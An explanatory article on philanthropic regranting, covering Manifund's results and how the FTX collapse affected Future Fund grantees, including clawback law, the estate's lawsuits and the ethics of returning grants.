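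The boldest claim concerns Timaeus, which merged into a new organization, Resolution, in 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Resolution $160 million. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors like investors in a startup. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of the grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a 53-fold return. Manifund's $143,000 would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget for all its regranting to date.

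This calculation measures how much money a project later raised, not how much good it did. It also depends on the share of the grant credited to Timaeus. Manifund considered a fifth conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but at a tenth the stake would be worth only $3.8 million. More seriously, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other early funding even without the regrant. If so, the regrant let Timaeus start some months sooner and gave it some financial security, and the later $160 million is little guide to the value of those benefits.

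By mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. In the 2025 cycle, regrantors eventually spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million budget, on 146 of these grants. The eight largest recipients got about 55 percent of that money. They included Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney that received $150,000 from one regrantor, and Lightcone Infrastructure, to which the Future Fund's staff had given $2 million in 2022. Manifund advises regrantors that bigger funders should already know about an organization that has raised over $1 million, but the regrantors who backed Lightcone argued that many of the usual funders would not support it.

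Manifund hopes to raise $2 million to $5 million for 2026, with bigger budgets for regrantors who have chosen grants well in the past. It is now more willing to invite professional grantmakers, whom it mostly left out in 2025 and whom the Future Fund also tried to avoid. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* offers a place to people who want to give away their own money.

These sums are small. Manifund lists $324.3 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, about 160 times what Manifund's regrantors gave in that cycle. By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund's regrantors had given six times Manifund's three-year total. Manifund's record makes it more believable that part-time grantmakers can spot good projects early, at least when the grants are small. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when a funder hands out more than $100 million in budgets at once. The regrantor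 who had misjudged the value of a network expected returns to fall quickly as any one person's budget grew, because each regrantor finds only a limited number of good projects and funds the best ones first. If that is right, Manifund's results are probably better per dollar than those of a program with budgets in the millions.

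## What happened to the grants after FTX collapsed

The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, in an open letter that a journalist posted on Twitter (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the integrity of the businesses behind the fund. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments, and offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

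When FTX collapsed, some grantees were still waiting for money they had been promised, some had money they hadn't spent, and some had already spent it on salaries, rent or computing. A single grantee could be in all three positions because the fund paid some grants in installments. Grantees still waiting for money lost income they had expected. Those with unspent money could stop spending and wait for legal advice, but those who had spent everything might have to repay it from savings or other donors' gifts. No public count shows how many regrants were unpaid, unspent or spent, or how many recipients returned the money.

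### Grants that never arrived

The Altruistic Agency gave free technical support to effective altruist organizations. In the first half of 2022 its founder, a software developer named Markus, worked with about 45 organizations and people and estimated that this saved them at least 900 hours. One client was a Future Fund regrantor, who suggested a proposal for hiring staff. The plan was to employ a developer and a director of operations in 2023.

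The fund approved the Altruistic Agency's grant but never paid it, according to Markus's account, *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* (2022). The public interest foundation Markus was setting up in Belgium needed a royal decree before it could open a bank account and receive the money. On November 9, while the decree was still pending, he learned that payouts had stopped. He lost the agency's funding for the next year and the salary he needed to qualify for residency in Belgium.

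A grantee with a binding agreement could ask the bankruptcy court for the unpaid money as an unsecured creditor, competing with everyone else FTX owed. Markus had signed no contract, so he probably had no such claim. But he concluded that he had "dodged a bullet", since he had no FTX money that anyone could demand back.

Other donors offered help within days. On November 13, Nonlinear, a small organization in the effective altruism movement, invited Future Fund grantees to apply for less than $10,000 each in bridge funding, using a form that took under ten minutes. The money came from Nonlinear's staff and other individual donors, and none came from FTX. Nonlinear later closed applications and sent people to larger funders. The organization High Impact Professionals announced a job-matching service for grantees, and Chris Leong announced a round of small AI safety grants, according to the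 EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*.

Open Philanthropy opened a larger program on November 16 for people working on biosecurity, AI risk or building the longtermist community. Grantees could apply if they had lost promised money or wanted to set aside what they had received so that they could return it. The form was short, and applicants could attach the proposal they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy hoped to answer within six weeks, sooner in urgent cases, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applications.

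Open Philanthropy's test was harder for people who had won regrants. The Future Fund had presumed that a regrantor's recommendation was sound and looked mainly for possible harm, while Open Philanthropy asked whether each project was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy was also about to raise its standard, because it had less competition as a donor and more applicants to choose from. Its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* gave the organization's rising rate of spending as another reason, said it did not yet know how far the standard would rise, and promised to give some weight to stability.

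Open Philanthropy later recorded $753,162 in grants to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers, a figure it updated in March 2024. This is only part of what the program paid out, because Open Philanthropy listed its grants to affected organizations separately. A reader asked after five months how many grants the program had made, but nobody answered in the thread.

### Why an innocent recipient might have to repay

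FTX filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which protects a company from its creditors while it gathers assets to pay them. The law also lets the company reverse some payments it made before the filing. Without this power, a failing company could give away money it owed to others. Creditors' lawyers call this a clawback, and there are two main kinds.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, a period that began in about mid-August 2022 for FTX. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying favored creditors ahead of the rest. A gift fits this description poorly because the donor usually owes the recipient nothing. One reader who consulted lawyers in November 2022 got the impression that such claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees.

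A fraudulent transfer claim can reach back two years, so it could cover every regrant, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can try to show that the company made the payment with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. Alternatively, it can try to show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or in similar financial trouble. Charitable gifts are easy to challenge on the second ground, because even excellent research by a grantee did not give FTX anything it could use to pay its customers.

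The FTX Foundation, which paid many of the grants, was not among the bankrupt companies. This gave its grantees some hope, but US law sometimes lets a bankrupt company's estate recover money from someone who received it through an intermediary. That recipient has a defense if they gave value for the money, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. The defense protects a grantee's employees and suppliers better than it protects the grantee, because employees and suppliers provided work or goods in return.

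Recipients could also argue that FTX was solvent when it paid them. Eric Monzo, a bankruptcy lawyer at Morris James, told The New York Times that solvency is typically the first issue disputed in a clawback case. The estate later expected to repay customers in full, which supports this argument, but a rise in asset values after the collapse does not prove that FTX could pay its debts in early 2022.

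According to Morris James, a case would generally begin with a demand letter from FTX's lawyers, followed by a lawsuit if the recipient did not pay. Demand letters cost almost nothing to send, so even people with small grants could expect one. Because the letter was only a request, a recipient could pay, negotiate a lower sum or wait to see whether the estate would sue.

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing, until November 2024, to bring such suits. It could have sought more time but apparently did not. Demand letters and negotiations did not extend the deadline for a recipient. Only a tolling agreement, a contract to extend the deadline, did that. Recipients who had not signed one and had not been sued by November 2024 were probably safe under US law.

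Recipients abroad may have to wait longer. One grantee in New Zealand expected to be completely certain of keeping the money only after six years, the time limit under that country's law. The grantee wasn't very worried, because New Zealand offers recipients better defenses and the grant was probably too small for the FTX estate to justify hiring local lawyers. A recipient with a large grant in another country would have more reason to get legal advice.

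Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to insure them against clawbacks, but it declined without giving its reasons. A commenter on its announcement suggested that insurance can attract the lawsuits it covers, because people are more likely to sue, and less willing to settle for a small sum, when they know the defendant is insured. The FTX estate would have had a similar reason to press grantees if it had known that a rich foundation would cover them.

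### What the estate recovered

In 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. The examiner's report, published that May, mentions a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. Lawyers had pursued these donations, starting with the largest, and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. They concluded that further action on the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in.

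Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several of the movement's main organizations, paid back $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The sum equals more than a third of the examiner's $70 million. Effective Ventures used only money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to spend on the settlement, so that new donors would not have to worry about paying for it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic research, also settled with the estate and returned FTX money.

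Neither settlement provides much information about regrants. Effective Ventures had received FTX money other than regrants, and the "re-grantees" in its court papers are people and groups to whom it had made grants itself, unrelated to the Future Fund's regrantors. The estate also sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure in May 2024, in a case listed in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). Lightcone's Future Fund grant had come from the fund's staff rather than a regrantor, so this suit is not a regranting case either, though it is easy to mistake for one.

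Most regrants were probably too small for the FTX estate to spend much effort recovering. About two-thirds of those made by mid-June 2022 were under $50,000, and a contested case could easily cost more than a typical grant of that size. The estate could have ignored all the grants under $50,000 and still pursued more than nine-tenths of the money. But it never published its cutoff, and many people who had received less than $50,000 got letters. Even if a grant had paid for only one summer of study, the recipient had to decide whether to hire a lawyer.

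### The lawsuits against Goodly Labs and Manifold

On November 8, 2024, three days before the deadline, the estate sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that had received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October. Goodly runs Public Editor, the news-labeling project that regrantors gave $500,000 to. The first payment matches the regrant in amount, so the suit very probably covers it, although the court's decision does not mention regranting.

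Goodly asked the court to dismiss the case. In February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware mostly refused, in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. A judge ruling on such a motion must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the estate still has to prove them.

Goodly mainly argued that its money had come from the FTX Foundation, which was not bankrupt. The complaint alleged that Bankman-Fried and the other insiders controlled both the foundation and the bankrupt companies, and that the money had passed from those companies through the foundation to Goodly on the same day. Owens found these allegations enough to treat the payments as the bankrupt companies' property for now.

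Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants to the fraud. Owens disagreed, reasoning that donations improved the insiders' public image, which helped to hide the fraud and attract investment. The complaint made this claim about all the foundation's donations. If other judges follow Owens, his reasoning could apply to nearly any of its grants, however worthwhile the project.

Owens dismissed the estate's claim of unjust enrichment, a separate ground for recovering a benefit that someone has no right to keep, because the complaint gave no facts suggesting that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. Owens allowed the estate to ask to amend that claim. The fraudulent transfer claims remained in place despite the lack of such facts.

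The estate sued Manifold Markets for $508,000 on the same day, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). In July 2025 it added Manifold's charity, now Manifund, to the suit and raised the demand to at least $1,508,000. Piancey (2026) reported in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that the case was still unresolved in September 2026.

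Manifold had received a $500,000 grant for its charity project and a $1 million regrant. The extra $1 million in the amended demand suggests that the estate now wants the regrant too. Unlike the money for Public Editor, the regrant to Manifold was an investment. Austin Chen calls the Future Fund's money "seed funding for Manifold" in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026). If FTX got a fairly priced stake in the company in return, Manifold can argue that FTX received equivalent value, which the recipient of a gift can't argue.

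### Whether to give the money back

The legal deadline did not settle whether grantees ought to keep the money. According to the estate, the FTX Foundation's funds came mainly from Alameda money mixed with customers' deposits. Grantees who kept their grants may therefore have kept money that customers never agreed to give. Markus thought that people trying to act morally should reject any benefit from immoral acts, and that FTX money would have tainted the agency.

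One forum user, discussing the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's grant, was inclined to favor returning immoral gains even if this meant canceling the projects they funded. But the user doubted that all of FTX's profits were immoral and didn't see how anyone could identify those that were. Returning one grant would also make very little difference to customers who had together lost billions.

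Returning money was easiest for people who had not spent it. One couple with a Future Fund grant stopped committing the rest of it in the days after the collapse. Someone who had already done several months of agreed work would have had to repay what were effectively their wages. For a charity, repayment could mean using donations meant for something else. Effective Ventures avoided this problem by asking its donors first.

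The case for returning money weakened as customers' prospects improved. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that the vast majority would probably receive 118 percent of what they had held. But the estate valued their holdings at the depressed prices of November 2022, so they missed the later rise in cryptocurrencies. Many customers had also sold their claims to hedge funds and other investors, early on for a few cents on the dollar. Some of the money returned in 2024 would therefore have benefited these investors rather than the people FTX had cheated.

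Nobody could count on this outcome in late 2022. The estate announced a process for voluntary returns that December, when customers had good reason to fear losing most of their savings. As far as anyone could tell, a grantee who returned money then was helping people in real difficulty. By July 2024, a forum post had argued that organizations that had returned FTX funds might be able to become creditors and recover some of the money.

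One grantee waited until the deadline had passed, then donated the whole grant, split between GiveWell's fund for its top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. The grantee avoided profiting from the fraud, and the money probably did more good there than it would have for customers who were already due to be repaid. But the donation did nothing for FTX's victims, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks stolen money belongs to its owners whatever else it could achieve.

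A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement suggested that a donor match whatever grantees voluntarily returned from their own pockets. Grantees would still pay half, so they would be less likely to decide they had a moral duty to return money just because someone else was paying. The idea suits people with savings better than it suits students who had already spent their grants on living expenses.

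### A hundred regrantors and one source of money

More than a hundred people made decisions in the regranting program, but nearly all the money came from the owners of one business. When FTX failed, regrantors were helpless, however good their judgment. Recipients who had found a sponsor through the program then had to compete for money from the few large donors left.

Markus had known from the start that the movement depended on a small group of similar funders, and he took the collapse as another warning to both charities and grantmakers. But a new project can't easily follow the advice to diversify its funding. The regrantors' job was to find people other donors did not yet know, and many of those people had no second donor to approach.

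A grantmaker can at least investigate its donors. In a comment under the resignation letter, a former Alameda employee recalled telling a handful of people, years earlier, that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, though most of them probably took it as an exaggeration. Someone at Lightcone had heard from many leaders in the movement that Bankman-Fried lied unusually often, but none of them had expected large-scale fraud. Effective Ventures later hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the crime.

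Lightcone took the Future Fund's money despite these doubts. Its representative reasoned that this freed up money from more responsible donors for other uses, and expected the fund to allow Lightcone more independence. The representative pushed to get a property loan from a different lender, since borrowing from the fund would have tied the two together for years. Another commenter suggested that grantees with such reservations state them publicly when they accept a grant, though few people whose salary depends on a donor are likely to do so.

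In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) argued that Open Philanthropy should have paid for an investigation of Bankman-Fried and of its own main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In November 2026, Young saw signs of a return to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and invited investigative journalists to apply for funding. Without access to FTX's accounts, an investigator might well have missed the fraud, but could have found the complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Those complaints would have been reason enough to tell grantees not to resign from a job or sign a lease before the money arrived.
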